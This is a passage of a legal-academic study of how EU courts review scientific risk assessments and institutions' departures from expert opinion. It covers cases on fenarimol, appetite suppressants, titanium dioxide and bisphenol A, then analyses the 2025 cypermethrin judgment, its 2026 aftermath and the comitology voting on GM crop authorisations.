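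Gowan, the company that had taken over the product, complained that the Commission had abandoned its first assessment without a scientific justification. The judges disagreed, reasoning that the directive did not undermine the scientific assessment because it still authorised fenarimol. The Commission had accepted in the recitals that the product could be expected to meet the legal requirements for the uses examined, so in the judges' view it had not ignored the science. It had taken different risk management measures from those the UK proposed, as it was entitled to do.

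On the precautionary principle, the judges found that worries about hormone disruption were not purely hypothetical. International test guidelines for such effects were still unfinished. The judges also mentioned several studies that the Commission had cited in its written observations to the Court, and scientific evidence that some governments had put forward in the standing committee. They did not describe the governments' evidence. They considered the restrictions proportionate, partly because the Commission could renew the approval after eighteen months and add other crops once it had fully assessed them.

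Alemanno (2011) criticised the *Gowan* judgment (C-77/09) in a note titled *Case C-79/09, Gowan Comércio Internacional e Serviços Lda v. Ministero della Salute*, which misprints the case number. According to Paskalev, Alemanno argued that the Court had reduced the duty to give reasons to a duty of production and given up its role as gatekeeper of precautionary action, weakening the legitimacy of decisions taken under uncertainty. Paskalev adds that the judges did not check whether the Commission could change its own position without a new justification. The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* similarly objects that the Court accepted the Commission's reliance on precaution without asking whether the Commission had done its analysis properly.

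The Court had a better case than its critics allow on one point. Experts had assessed hormone disruption with the best tests available, but better ones were on the way, so a short approval with an early reassessment was sensible. However, the judges never compared the Commission's reasons with the experts' findings in the way *Pfizer* requires. To persuade a court, the Commission would have had to explain what, besides national governments' objections, had made ten years too long by 2006. The judges also relied on studies cited in the Commission's court papers, which is troubling. One of the main purposes of stating reasons is to let the people affected judge whether a challenge is worthwhile before they sue, and they cannot do that if an institution can supply its science afterwards.

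### The link between evidence and conclusion in medicines

In *Artegodan* the judges were stricter, although the Commission had followed its scientific committee. The case concerned amfepramone, phentermine and other appetite suppressants related to amphetamine, which doctors had long prescribed for obesity. In 1996 the committee reviewed them because of a link to a rare and usually fatal disease of the blood vessels in the lungs. It found that patients lost 2 to 5 kilograms on average in the short term, but regained the weight as soon as treatment ended. It still considered the balance of benefits and risks favourable, provided the manufacturers changed the product information.

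Three years later the same committee concluded that the medicines did not work. It had changed its standard for success and now wanted to see a substantial loss of weight that lasted at least a year. It had found no new danger, and it thought the only two new studies, on amfepramone and phentermine, were too poor to be informative. The Commission said the new standard reflected a change in the consensus among doctors, and in March 2000 it ordered member states to withdraw the medicines' authorisations.

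The Court of First Instance said it could not replace the committee's assessment with its own. It could check only that the committee had functioned properly, that its opinion was internally consistent and that its reasons were adequate. The reasons had to establish "a comprehensible link" between the medical or scientific findings and the conclusions. The committee also had to name the main reports it relied on and, if it departed significantly from the companies' expert reports, explain why. The court considered this obligation especially strict when the science was uncertain. Although the committee's opinion did not bind the Commission, any unlawfulness in it made the Commission's decision unlawful too.

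The judges then looked for what had changed since 1996. An authority that withdraws a medicine's authorisation before it expires has to prove that the conditions for withdrawal are met, and it normally needs new data to do so. The committee had used the same data on the medicines' effects as before. A change of medical opinion could not by itself justify withdrawal if nothing new had prompted it.

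The judges also did not accept that the consensus existed in the form the Commission described. They found that none of the four sets of guidelines it relied on laid down the new standard. Some passages concerned trials of new medicines, and others the treatment of obesity as a whole, including diet. One sentence about lasting weight loss closely resembled what the committee had written in 1996, when it reached the opposite conclusion. The judges could establish this by comparing documents, without deciding whether a temporary loss of a few kilograms is worth the risk. They annulled the withdrawals for the companies that had sued. On appeal in 2003, the Court of Justice upheld the annulment because the Commission had lacked the power to adopt the decisions, and did not rule on the scientific reasoning.

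Later judges kept the requirement of a comprehensible link, but it does not always help the manufacturer. Krajewski describes a case about a contrast agent that doctors inject before an MRI scan. Studies had found that gadolinium, a metal in the product, accumulated in the brain and could stay there for a year or more. Nobody had shown that it caused neurological harm, and the manufacturer pointed out that patients had received 300 million doses of such agents since 1988. The scientific committees replied that long-term data were limited and that symptoms might be slow to appear and hard to notice. The General Court upheld the product's suspension. Unlike the Commission in *Artegodan*, the committees had a new finding about the product, and the judges could see how it led to the committees' conclusion even though the size of the danger was unknown.

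### Titanium dioxide and the limits of judicial review

The courts recently had to decide how closely judges may examine a calculation when looking for a manifest error. The dispute concerned titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paints, medicines, food and toys. In 2017 the risk assessment committee of ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, concluded that it was suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. The Commission adopted that classification in 2019 for powders containing at least 1% of particles no wider than 10 micrometres, and manufacturers and users of the pigment sued.

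They challenged a study in which rats had inhaled the powder. If the dose was so high that it clogged the rats' lungs, the tumours might be poor evidence about titanium dioxide itself. The committee had estimated how overloaded the lungs were, using a value for the density of the particles. But the particles clump together, and clumps are less dense than single particles, so the same weight of powder takes up more room. The lungs could have been more overloaded than the committee calculated. In November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification for manifest error, because the committee had not taken proper account of this clumping.

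France and the Commission appealed, arguing that the General Court had overstepped the limits of its review. Bergeson and Hutton's *EU Advocate General Recommends Overturning Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling* (2025) reports that the Advocate General recommended setting the judgment aside. The Court of Justice agreed that the General Court had gone too far but still upheld the annulment on 1 August 2025. According to the Court's press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), the General Court should not have decided for itself whether the committee's density value was appropriate, because that required a scientific assessment, but it was entitled to find that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors.

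Under this ruling, judges may object that a committee left clumping out of its calculation, but they may not choose the right density. This distinction is useful because it lets the committee redo the calculation and possibly reach the same result. But it is not fully clear, because judges can tell that clumping is relevant only if they have some idea of how much it could change the answer, which is already a scientific judgment. Bailleux argues in a comment on the case that the Court relied on conceptual distinctions that reveal its reluctance to carry out a genuine review for manifest error.

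An earlier case about a tar product shows how the search for missing factors can go wrong. The Commission estimated the tar's toxicity to aquatic life by adding up the toxicity of its components. This method overstated the danger because the tar as a whole barely dissolves in water. The companies' preferred method allowed for that but understated the danger. The EU courts found a manifest error because the Commission had ignored the tar's low solubility. According to Krajewski, the legal scholar Leonelli doubted whether a scientist could add that factor without in effect choosing a different method. She thought the Commission should have openly defended choosing the more cautious method, instead of arguing that the legislation prevented it from considering solubility. In a later case, however, the General Court took the view that the Commission could have kept its method and still allowed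 for solubility.

The Commission had followed its experts on titanium dioxide, as it had on appetite suppressants. Agreeing with an expert body therefore does not protect a decision if the body's own reasoning is defective. A politician who wants to override an opinion can cite the same kinds of defect that a court would accept, such as a relevant factor the experts left out, as the scientific reason that *Pfizer* requires.

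### The dispute over how strict *Pfizer* is

Commentators have disagreed about the *Pfizer* test from the start. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, thought the judges had balanced some latitude for the institutions with review close enough to prevent abuse of the precautionary principle. According to Paskalev, Joseph Corkin believed the judges had set the "evidential bar so low" that the institutions could usually protect their measures from review, even when the scientific advice was inconvenient.

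Damian Chalmers read the same judgment as imposing a heavy burden. In his view, the Council could depart from SCAN's opinion only because it had other scientific evidence of equivalent value and had explained why it disagreed. Elizabeth Fisher feared that such demands would make it harder for institutions to react to unexpected dangers.

Paskalev argues that both sides are partly right because they measure different things. Corkin considers how many outcomes remain open to an institution, and after *Pfizer* it can still ban a product or leave it on the market when the evidence is inconclusive. Chalmers considers how much work the institution must do to justify its choice, and that work has increased. In *FEDESA*, an earlier case on hormones in livestock, the Court of Justice reviewed a Council ban only lightly. The *Pfizer* judgment is about ten times as long, at 519 paragraphs, and the judges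 examined the scientific dispute in detail before upholding the ban.

Paskalev also answers the objection that judges are not scientists. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if its premises are also true. He thinks the judges in *Pfizer* tested only the validity of the Council's argument. They checked whether the Council had distorted SCAN's findings and whether it could logically draw its conclusions from the evidence. He compares them to an academic reviewer, who examines an argument closely without replacing the author's conclusions with his own.

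Paskalev also contrasts *Pfizer* with *Lochner*, the 1905 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. The *Lochner* judges weighed the health arguments themselves and substituted their view for the legislature's. He argues that the judges in *Pfizer* left the final choice to the political authorities because the evidence allowed more than one conclusion.

This works well for some errors. A judge needs no medical training to see that the kidney disease in the invented example came before the preservative. In *Artegodan*, the judges likewise only had to notice that the conclusion had changed while the data had stayed the same. But most scientific arguments are not deductively valid. Tumours in rats make it more likely that a substance causes cancer in people, but they do not prove it. How much more likely depends on biology that the institution may not have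 explained and the judge may not know. Paskalev admits that ten years after *Pfizer* no judgment had matched its rigour, and that he may be overestimating what courts can do.

### What generalist judges can know

Krajewski is more doubtful. He argues that judges can check whether a scientific account is consistent but often cannot tell whether it is reliable. A consistent account can still be wrong throughout, for instance if it repeats the same mistake at every step. He borrows the philosopher Susan Haack's comparison of assessing evidence to solving a crossword. A scientist tests a new answer against the clue and the answers already filled in. A judge gets the clue from the parties but has few filled-in answers to check against.

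Much of what scientists know is also hard to put into words. Krajewski draws on Collins and Evans, who call this tacit knowledge and argue that people can acquire it only by spending time with those who have it. An experienced toxicologist may sense, without having a rule for it, that a study is too small or its conclusions too strong. Lawyers can't easily put that sense into a written pleading. Krajewski expects courts to face the same problem in disputes about AI regulation.

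The organisation of the EU courts makes the problem worse. Judges do not specialise fully in one field, partly because member states nominate them and might disagree over who gets which portfolio. The rules allow judges to appoint experts, but judges do not use this power, and at hearings they speak only with lawyers. Appointing experts would not fully solve the problem, because if a company criticised the court's expert, the judges would need a way to assess that criticism, perhaps by appointing another expert.

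Krajewski illustrates the result with a case on bisphenol A, a chemical that ECHA had identified as a hormone disruptor. Its manufacturer complained that the agency had dismissed reliable studies. ECHA had weighed many studies of differing quality, which requires scientific judgment. The General Court said it would intervene only if ECHA had completely and wrongly disregarded a reliable study that would have made the final decision implausible. It then checked at length that ECHA's reasons for accepting some studies and rejecting others were intelligible and plausible. Krajewski does not say that the judges were wrong, but he thinks a reader cannot tell whether they formed their own view. They may have deferred to the agency almost completely while seeming to review its decision thoroughly. This is also a reason for caution about Paskalev's point on the length of *Pfizer*, since a court can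 write a long judgment without reviewing the agency's decision closely.

He compares the courts with ECHA's Board of Appeal, an independent panel inside the agency that hears challenges to some of ECHA's decisions. Three members hear each case, one of them a technical specialist. The Board works only on chemicals, and scientists as well as lawyers can speak at its hearings. It can annul a decision for an ordinary error, whereas the General Court requires a manifest one.

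In a case about whether aluminium salts might damage genes, the Board compared the two sides' laboratory studies and found the companies' more reliable, because those ECHA relied on had gaps in their reporting and departed from international test guidelines. In another case, a substance had caused tumours in rodents, and the company argued that this happened through a receptor that humans do not have. The Board examined the studies, found them inconclusive and upheld ECHA's concern as a precaution, calling the dispute a difference of scientific opinion. Krajewski prefers this kind of deference because the Board first examined the science and then openly acknowledged that it was deferring.

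The Board's three members cannot match the dozens of specialists who contribute to an ECHA decision, and they too depend largely on what the parties submit. More importantly for overrides, the Board reviews the agency, not the Commission or the Council. According to Krajewski, the EU could not create a board with binding powers over them, because the Treaties protect their autonomy. It could create one that makes recommendations and require the institution to answer them. Even if the institution rejected a recommendation, judges could compare its reply with a specialist's criticism. He puts more hope in openness, rules on conflicts of interest and bodies such as the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions and for which he works.

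His argument is strongest when a company attacks an opinion that the Commission has followed, as with bisphenol A. The judges then have no independent means of choosing between the company's science and the agency's. In an override, the agency's independent opinion is itself evidence against the institution. The judges don't need to know whether the experts' findings are right to check whether the institution answered each of them.

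In a 2023 case that Krajewski discusses, an expert opinion helped judges review a Commission decision, although the decision was not a simple override. The Commission had authorised certain uses of chromium trioxide, a hazardous chemical. It accepted that the risk was not adequately controlled but held that the economic and social benefits outweighed it. The European Parliament sued. ECHA's risk assessment committee had written that the applicant's data had serious shortcomings, and the Court of Justice concluded that the Commission could not weigh the benefits against a risk whose size it did not know. The Commission had also failed to establish that no suitable alternatives existed, as the law required. The judges could see that the committee's opinion did not support the Commission's conclusions without having to assess the danger of chromium trioxide themselves.

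An institution can weaken this advantage by answering an unwelcome opinion with a report from other qualified experts. The judges can still check whether the report addresses the opinion's findings, but they are no better able to decide which is right than they were in the bisphenol A case.

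## Permitting a product despite an unfavourable opinion: the cypermethrin case

In November 2021 the Commission renewed the EU's approval of cypermethrin, an insecticide, although EFSA had been unable to identify any safe use among those the manufacturers proposed. This kind of override, which permits a product despite an unfavourable opinion, was not at issue in *Pfizer*. Pesticide Action Network Europe (PAN Europe), an environmental organisation, challenged the renewal. It lost in the General Court in February 2024 but won most of its appeal to the Court of Justice in December 2025.

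### What EFSA found

Cypermethrin is highly toxic to insects and belongs to the pyrethroids, a family of insecticides that European farmers use widely. The EU first approved it in 2005. The approval was due to expire in 2016, but the Commission repeatedly extended it because the reassessment was late.

In the EU, the Commission approves a pesticide's active substance, and national authorities then authorise the products that contain it. To get a substance approved or renewed, its manufacturers must show that at least one product is safe in at least one "representative use", such as spraying wheat at a given dose. Under realistic conditions, that use must not harm human or animal health or have an unacceptable effect on the environment. One member state, the rapporteur (Belgium for cypermethrin, according to PAN Europe), writes the first assessment. EFSA then reviews it and publishes its own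 conclusions.

In July 2018 EFSA identified four "critical areas of concern". The EU Court of Justice's French-language judgment in the case, *Arrêt de la Cour* (2025), lists three situations in which EFSA uses this label. In the first, EFSA has enough information but still cannot conclude that at least one representative use is likely to be safe. In the second, missing data prevent a detailed assessment, and a simpler one does not support that conclusion either. In the third, EFSA does not expect the substance to meet the approval criteria. A critical area of concern is therefore an unfavourable opinion in itself.

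Three of the four concerns were high risks to aquatic organisms, honeybees, and non-target arthropods outside the sprayed area, meaning insects, spiders and their relatives that the farmer is not trying to kill. The fourth was a lack of information. EFSA did not know the composition of the batches used in the manufacturers' ecotoxicity studies, so it could not tell whether the results applied to the product that farmers would spray. The new batches also contained impurities absent from the material tested for the first approval. The manufacturers had submitted predictions of the impurities' effects based on their chemical structure, but EFSA did not consider these enough to rule out damage to DNA (genotoxicity).

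EFSA also recorded many data gaps that it did not class as critical (24, by PAN Europe's count). One concerned isomers, which are molecules made of the same atoms in different arrangements. Cypermethrin is a mixture of eight isomers, and EU rules require manufacturers to report how toxic each one is, but EFSA had received no specific studies of this. Neither EFSA nor the rapporteur explicitly discussed the long-term toxicity of the complete product, which contains ingredients besides cypermethrin.

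The last uncertainty was whether cypermethrin is an endocrine (hormone) disruptor. EU law bars approval of a pesticide that may harm people in this way, unless their exposure to it is negligible. To identify a disruptor under criteria that took effect in November 2018, assessors must find a harmful effect, a hormonal mechanism and a causal link between them. According to PAN Europe, EFSA had acknowledged that cypermethrin acts on hormones but said it lacked the data to decide whether the substance was an endocrine disruptor.

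### How the Commission renewed the approval

In January 2019 the Commission proposed renewing the approval for autumn and winter use only, to protect bees and water, and requiring farmers to cut spray drift (the part of the spray that leaves the treated area) by 95%. Most member states refused to support these restrictions. The Commission then asked EFSA which measures would reduce the risks enough.

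EFSA answered in September 2019 that the risk to bees would be low if farmers did not spray flowering crops, kept flowering weeds out of the field and cut drift by 54%. The risk to aquatic organisms and non-target arthropods would be low only if drift were cut by more than 95%, which EFSA called "challenging in practice" because of wind and uneven ground. It also noted that the available studies did not cover autumn spraying, which the Commission's first proposal would have allowed.

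In cereals and oilseed rape, EFSA calculated that the risk to arthropods would be acceptable only if drift were cut by at least 99.3%, which would require an unsprayed strip 150 metres wide. A 95% cut lets through about seven times as much drift. A 150-metre strip is also hard to fit into a farm. If a square field of nine hectares, 300 metres on each side, were surrounded by wild land, a strip that wide along every edge would leave nothing to spray. For potatoes, even a 250-metre strip and a 99.6% cut were not enough.

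The Commission nevertheless renewed the approval on 24 November 2021. To protect arthropods, it required national authorities to ensure that no more than 5.8 milligrams of cypermethrin per hectare reached land outside the field, the level EFSA had associated with a low risk. On paper, this limit was stricter than the 95% cut that most governments had refused to support in 2019. But the Commission prescribed no strip width and left open how farmers were to meet the limit, which probably made it easier for governments to accept. Germany had objected in October 2021 that the drift measures were unrealistic.

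The European Commission gave little explanation for its decision. In the recitals to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2049* (2021), it recorded that EFSA had delivered a conclusion on whether cypermethrin could be expected to meet the approval criteria, but did not report what that conclusion was or mention the critical areas of concern. It wrote that the representative uses met the criteria "provided that appropriate mitigation measures are taken". It also considered that cypermethrin was not an endocrine disruptor, but asked the manufacturers for an updated assessment to "increase the confidence" in that view. Someone who read only these recitals would not have realised that the Commission was overriding EFSA.

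### A risk the Commission says it can reduce

In January 2022, PAN Europe asked the Commission to review the renewal, using a right that environmental organisations had gained the year before. The Commission refused in June 2022 and attached its reasons, which were fuller than the recitals. PAN Europe then sued over that refusal.

It argued that the Commission had no discretion once EFSA had identified critical areas of concern. The Commission replied that a critical area of concern did not necessarily mean that a substance failed the approval criteria, and that, as risk manager, it could impose conditions that reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It added that these conditions had a scientific basis because it had taken them from EFSA's 2019 statement.

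This argument is good in principle, as the example of bees shows. EFSA had found a high risk to bees but named a few ordinary precautions that would make it low. If the Commission had been unable to approve cypermethrin with those precautions, it would have had to ban it because of a danger that farmers could avoid. The argument is weaker if nobody has shown that farmers can carry out the precautions, because the Commission may then be accepting the original risk while claiming to have reduced it.

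The General Court accepted the Commission's argument on 21 February 2024, with a condition. According to the official summary of the judgment, *Pesticide Action Network Europe (PAN Europe) contre Commission européenne* (General Court of the EU, 2024), the critical areas of concern did not take away the Commission's discretion, and the Commission may tolerate more risk to the environment than to human or animal health. But it may renew a substance with such concerns only if there is sufficient proof that mitigation measures make it meet the approval criteria. The measures must work "actually and not theoretically", according to the press release on the judgment, *Plant protection products* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2024).

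The judges then applied this rule leniently. They noted that the Commission had not blindly trusted a handful of member states, because it had said the standing committee of national representatives had identified a safe use. They added that national authorities would have to check whether the drift measures were practicable when authorising individual products, and could not authorise a product if the measures proved impossible. The General Court therefore never established whether anyone had shown that a farmer could cut drift by 99%, and it dismissed the whole case.

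*Renewal of an active substance found in an insecticide* (de Sadeleer, 2024) suggests that the General Court applied the precautionary principle "too formally". The Court's treatment of spray drift supports this criticism, since the judges stated a demanding test and then accepted the Commission's assurance that it had been met.

### The Advocate General's opinion

Advocate General Kokott gave her opinion on the appeal on 5 June 2025. According to PAN Europe's *Advocate General slams Commission's handling of Cypermethrin case*, she found four failures, concerning the isomers, the long-term toxicity of the product, the drift measures and the possible genotoxicity of the impurities. She also thought the Commission had relied too heavily on the rapporteur where it disagreed with EFSA. She sided with the Commission on endocrine disruption.

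EFSA had calculated the necessary reductions itself, at the Commission's request. PAN Europe, a party to the case, overstates what EFSA had found. In its press release on the opinion, *EU Court Advocate General considers EU re-approval of pesticide cypermethrin unlawful*, it accused the Commission of "fabricating" the 99% reduction. The weakness in the Commission's case was that EFSA doubted farmers could achieve the reductions.

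### What the Commission has to show

On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice set aside much of the General Court's judgment and decided the case itself. It first rejected PAN Europe's claim that EFSA has final authority over the risk assessment. The Commission must take account of both EFSA's conclusions and the rapporteur's report. If they conflict, the Commission makes the complex scientific judgment itself, subject to the usual limited review and the duty of care.

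Paragraph 102 sets out the central rule. If the risk assessment identifies critical areas of concern, the Commission may not, in principle, depart from its results unless there is sufficient proof that mitigation measures make the substance meet the approval criteria despite those concerns. The Court of Justice found that the General Court had stated this rule correctly but had not enforced it.

On spray drift, the Commission argued that the standing committee could not have supported the renewal unless its members believed that a safe use existed. It reasoned that because only Germany had called the measures to reduce drift unrealistic, the other governments' experts must have thought them realistic. The judges rejected this inference because one government's objection does not prove that the others had evidence to the contrary, and the Commission had produced none. Its only scientific source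 was EFSA's 2019 statement, in which the agency questioned whether the measures were practicable.

The judges also barred the Commission from leaving national authorities to decide whether a substance can be used safely. Those authorities must check each product, but the Commission must first establish that at least one representative use is safe under realistic conditions. Otherwise it could approve a substance without knowing whether it had any safe use.

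The judges were just as strict about the untested impurities. The Commission had relied on a 2019 email in which the rapporteur reported that the old and new material were equivalent, and suggested leaving the data gap to national authorities or the next renewal. But EFSA had already taken the rapporteur's view of the batches into account when it raised its concern. In the email, the rapporteur gave no new assessment of the impurities and admitted that data were missing. The General Court should have explained why the rapporteur's view prevailed over EFSA's.

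The Commission had also written that EFSA later "confirmed" that hexane, a solvent, was the only impurity that mattered. The judges found no document in which EFSA did so, and EFSA's published conclusions indicated the opposite. The Commission had raised the minimum purity from 900 to 920 grams per kilogram and limited hexane to 5 grams, but this did not solve the problem. Each kilogram could still contain up to 75 grams of other impurities, and a smaller amount of an unknown substance may be more dangerous than a larger amount of a familiar one. The judges held that the Commission had breached both its duty to examine the evidence carefully and its duty to state adequate reasons.

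In the cypermethrin case, the Commission had to be able to point to a specific study or document that a judge could check. This is stricter than *Gowan*, in which the same court relied on scientific evidence that governments had put forward in a committee, but did not describe that evidence. However, in *Gowan* the Commission was restricting a fungicide and had to show only that a worry was more than hypothetical, whereas with cypermethrin it was permitting a product and had to show that a use was safe.

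### Missing data and silent experts

The Commission had asked the manufacturers to supply data on the toxicity of the isomers by December 2023, two years after the renewal. EU law allows it to request such "confirmatory information" after an approval in some cases, for example when new requirements appear during the assessment. The Commission argued that the data had been complete when the manufacturers applied, because EFSA published its guidance on isomers only in 2019. The judges held that the obligation to provide the data did not depend on any guidance, and that the Commission could not approve the substance first and collect compulsory data afterwards.

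On long-term toxicity, the Commission relied mostly on the fact that neither EFSA nor the rapporteur had raised concerns about the representative product, Cypermethrin 500 EC, and that national authorities had already authorised it. The judges replied that the safety of a pesticide cannot be presumed. If EFSA had not examined long-term toxicity, the lack of concerns did not show that the product was harmless. They added that national authorisations might be decades old and based on outdated science.

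The Commission also pointed to safety data sheets for each ingredient and to a confidential volume of the rapporteur's report. But separate data sheets do not show how toxic the ingredients are together. The General Court had criticised PAN Europe for failing to cast doubt on the assessment in the confidential volume, which PAN Europe was not allowed to read and the General Court had never asked to see. The Court of Justice considered this an error of law.

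A politician who overrides an agency's opinion can mislead people by saying, truthfully, that the experts raised no objection on some point when nobody had asked them to examine it. After this judgment, the Commission must show that somebody carried out the assessment the law requires.

### Where PAN Europe lost

PAN Europe lost on endocrine disruption, although EFSA had not been able to reach a conclusion. It argued that doubt should never benefit the manufacturer, especially on a ground that excludes approval altogether. The judges held that, under the endocrine criteria, approval depends on whether the available evidence establishes that a substance has endocrine-disrupting effects, and manufacturers do not have to prove that it has none. The Commission had concluded that one of the three elements, a harmful effect on human health, was missing, and PAN Europe had not properly contested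 that conclusion on appeal.

This is hard to reconcile with the judges' approach to long-term toxicity, where they insisted that safety cannot be presumed. They derived the difference from the wording of the legislation, but its effect is odd. The Commission must have positive evidence that a product is not toxic in the long term, yet it may renew a substance's approval while experts still lack the data to say whether it disrupts hormones. The Commission can therefore rely on a lack of data to permit a pesticide, as the Council did to ban virginiamycin in *Pfizer*, if the legislator has worded the criterion that way.

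The judges also refused to treat the 24 data gaps as a sufficient reason to ban cypermethrin. They noted that EFSA had not classed the gaps as critical areas of concern, so PAN Europe had to explain why they should have led to a refusal. EFSA's classification now has considerable legal weight. If EFSA calls a gap critical, the Commission has to justify approval. Otherwise, the challenger normally has to show why the gap matters, unless, as with the isomers, the law required the missing data from the start. Manufacturers and governments therefore have a reason to press EFSA not to call a gap critical.

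The complaint about aquatic organisms also failed, although EFSA had called for a cut in spray drift of more than 95% to protect them too. Here PAN Europe had challenged other parts of the General Court's reasoning, such as its treatment of autumn spraying and of water legislation. The judges found those complaints partly inadmissible and partly unfounded, so their decision gives little indication of whether the measures would protect fish.

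### The relation to *Pfizer*

The Court of Justice of the EU did not cite *Pfizer* in its judgment, so it neither confirmed nor formally extended the test in paragraph 199 of that case. It based the duty to examine the evidence and give reasons on other precedents, beginning with a 1991 judgment involving the Technical University of Munich. It based the requirement to prove a use's safety on the pesticide regulation and on *Blaise*, a 2019 judgment on the same regulation.

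The two cases still had similar results. In *Pfizer* the judges held that a committee of government representatives could not replace independent scientific advice, and in the cypermethrin case a vote in such a committee could not prove that a use was safe. In both cases the institution also had to answer the experts' findings with material of scientific value.

The cypermethrin rule is in one respect more demanding than the rule in *Pfizer*, under which an institution may disagree with its experts if it has reasons of at least equal scientific quality. Under paragraph 102, the Commission must prove that the measures bring the substance within the legal criteria, so a well-argued disagreement is not enough. But the rule depends on legislation that makes manufacturers prove safety before approval. A court could not simply apply it in fields where products are lawful until an authority shows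 them to be dangerous.

### What happened to the approval

The Court of Justice annulled parts of the Commission's June 2022 refusal, which PAN Europe had challenged, but did not annul the 2021 regulation that renewed the approval. PAN Europe blurred this difference in its press release on the judgment, *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved by the European Commission*, although it explained further down that the judges had annulled the refusal. It expected the Commission would have to withdraw the approval.

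In May 2026 PAN Europe wrote to the Commission to ask how it would comply. In *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* (2026), it alleged that the Commission had also relied on unproven mitigation measures when it renewed abamectin, captan and quinolin-8-ol. It also alleged that the measures in a proposal to renew mecoprop-P did not adequately address a risk to children. These are a litigant's allegations, but if they are correct, cypermethrin was not an isolated case.

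The European Commission replied on 13 July 2026 in its *Décision de la Commission relative à la demande de réexamen interne* (2026), accepting that all four complaints were well founded on the information available in 2021. It did not withdraw the approval, but opened a review under Article 21 of the pesticide regulation, which allows it to withdraw or amend an approval if the criteria are no longer met. It said it would consider the four issues together with any other scientific knowledge now available, and it set no deadline.

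Cypermethrin therefore stayed on the market. Its 2021 approval runs until 31 January 2029 unless the Commission ends it earlier. According to PAN Europe's letter, Belgium granted special permission in 2026 for uses of cypermethrin that had been banned since 2021.

PAN Europe's *European Commission delays ban on cypermethrin despite EU Court judgement* calls the decision unacceptable and accuses the Commission of buying time. The Commission's course is partly defensible, since the judges found only that it had not shown cypermethrin to be safe, not that the substance was dangerous, and better data may have arrived since 2021. But the law requires proof of safety before approval, and the Commission has now accepted that its case for renewal had serious gaps. Leaving the approval in force while it looks for the missing proof gives manufacturers the benefit of the doubt, which the regulation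 was meant to prevent.

### Whether mitigation is still an easy reason

Promising to reduce a risk is an attractive way to override an unfavourable opinion, because politicians do not have to say that the experts were wrong or that a larger harvest justifies killing insects. They can accept the whole opinion and add a condition. The Commission did this for cypermethrin in 2021, using a number that EFSA itself had supplied as the condition.

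Promising a measure to reduce the risk is no longer enough to justify approving a pesticide with a critical area of concern. A challenger can now succeed by showing that the Commission has no evidence that the measure works on real farms, especially if the experts doubted that it was practicable. The Commission can't make up for the missing evidence with a committee vote, an unexplained assurance from one government or a plan to let national authorities check later. It also can't answer a concern about one danger with tests for another, as it did when it cited studies of reproductive toxicity in reply to a concern about genotoxicity.

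Admitting that the risk remains would not clearly help the Commission either. The pesticide regulation forbids only "unacceptable" effects on the environment, so the Commission might argue that some harm to insects beside a field is acceptable. But the judges mentioned only one way to overcome a critical area of concern, proof that mitigation works, and they did not say whether the Commission could instead decide to tolerate more harm.

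The Commission can still meet the test with one product and one realistic use. If field trials showed that oilseed rape farmers could keep drift below the limit in ordinary wind by using a particular nozzle and leaving an unsprayed strip, the Commission could renew the approval on that basis, even if potato farmers still could not meet the limit. National authorities would still have to refuse products for potatoes. Ordinary precautions that the experts consider sufficient, like those for bees, should also survive a legal challenge.

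Weak reasons were still enough to keep cypermethrin on the market for years. The Commission renewed the approval in 2021, lost in court four years later and then began another review while the insecticide was still on sale.

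## Committee deadlock over genetically modified crops

The Commission follows EFSA's opinions on genetically modified (GM) crops, unlike in the cypermethrin case, where it departed from EFSA's opinion and explained itself badly. Many national governments, however, disagree with EFSA on GM crops. When EFSA finds a crop safe, the Commission proposes to authorise it, and the governments' representatives fail to reach a qualified majority for or against. The Commission then authorises the crop on its own. Governments that vote against authorisation are trying to override EFSA in favour of more caution, but they do not have to explain why.

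### From application to decision

A company needs EU authorisation to sell food or feed made from a GM crop, even if farmers grow the crop only outside Europe. Most disputed applications concern such imports, mainly of maize, soybeans and cotton. EFSA assesses the crop and considers comments from national authorities before it publishes its opinion. The Commission then sends a draft decision to the standing committee of national representatives, which is chaired by a Commission official who has no vote.

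This system of committees is known as comitology. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011), the representatives approve or reject a draft by qualified majority, which takes 55% of the member states representing 65% of the EU's population. If neither side reaches that majority, the result is "no opinion", as in *Pfizer*. What the Commission can do next depends on the result and on the committee:

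| Result | In the standing committee | In the appeal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority for | The Commission must adopt the draft | The Commission must adopt the draft |
| Qualified majority against | The Commission may not adopt it, but can amend it or appeal | The Commission may not adopt it |
| No opinion | The Commission may not adopt a draft on health protection, but can amend it or appeal | The Commission may adopt it |

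After a first "no opinion" on a GM authorisation, the Commission has to amend the draft or take it to the appeal committee within a month. On many other subjects it could adopt the draft at this point, but a GM authorisation concerns the protection of health. The appeal committee also consists of government representatives under a Commission chair, so the same governments vote again, although they can send someone more senior.

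After a second "no opinion", the 2011 regulation allows the Commission to adopt the draft but does not oblige it to. The Commission can therefore decide against the company, but it cannot drop the matter, because in its view the legislation on GM food requires a decision on every application.

The legislators also included a political promise in the preamble that, on sensitive subjects such as food safety, the Commission will as far as possible avoid overriding any "predominant position" against a measure in the appeal committee. They did not define "predominant position" or repeat the promise in the articles, so a government would find it hard to enforce in court.

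### Why fifteen votes against were not enough

On 16 May 2017, the appeal committee voted on imports of a GM cotton and a GM maize, according to Agence Europe's *Not a big enough majority in appeals committee to approve or reject*. The cotton, GHB119, tolerates the herbicide glufosinate. Twelve states voted for it, 15 against, and one abstained, according to *GMOs again fail to secure Member State support*, a press release from the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament.

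The EU then had 28 members, and a qualified majority needed at least 55% of them, or 16 states. The supporters were four states short and the opponents one short. A qualified majority requires both enough states and enough people, so neither side could have won, whatever its share of the population.

The vote on the maize, DAS-40278-9, was 11 for and 16 against, with one abstention. This time the opponents had enough states for a qualified majority, but there still wasn't one, so the 16 states must have represented less than 65% of the population.

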